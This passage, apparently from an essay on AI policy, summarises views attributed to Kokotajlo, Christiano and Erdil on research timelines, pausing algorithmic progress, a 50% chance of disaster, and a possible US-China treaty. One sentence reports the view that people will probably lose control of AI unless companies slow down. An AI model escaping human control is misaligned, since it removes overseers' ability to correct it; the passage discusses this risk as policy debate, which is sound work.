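If Kokotajlo is right, a ten-year research programme will probably be late whenever it starts. Only faster work or a later arrival of the AI would help. That is why Christiano wants to pause progress on algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies move as fast as they can. Kokotajlo also thinks people will probably lose control unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil thinks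 it is too early to pause, but agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a workable plan and that the United States should stop antagonising China if the plan may require a global treaty.
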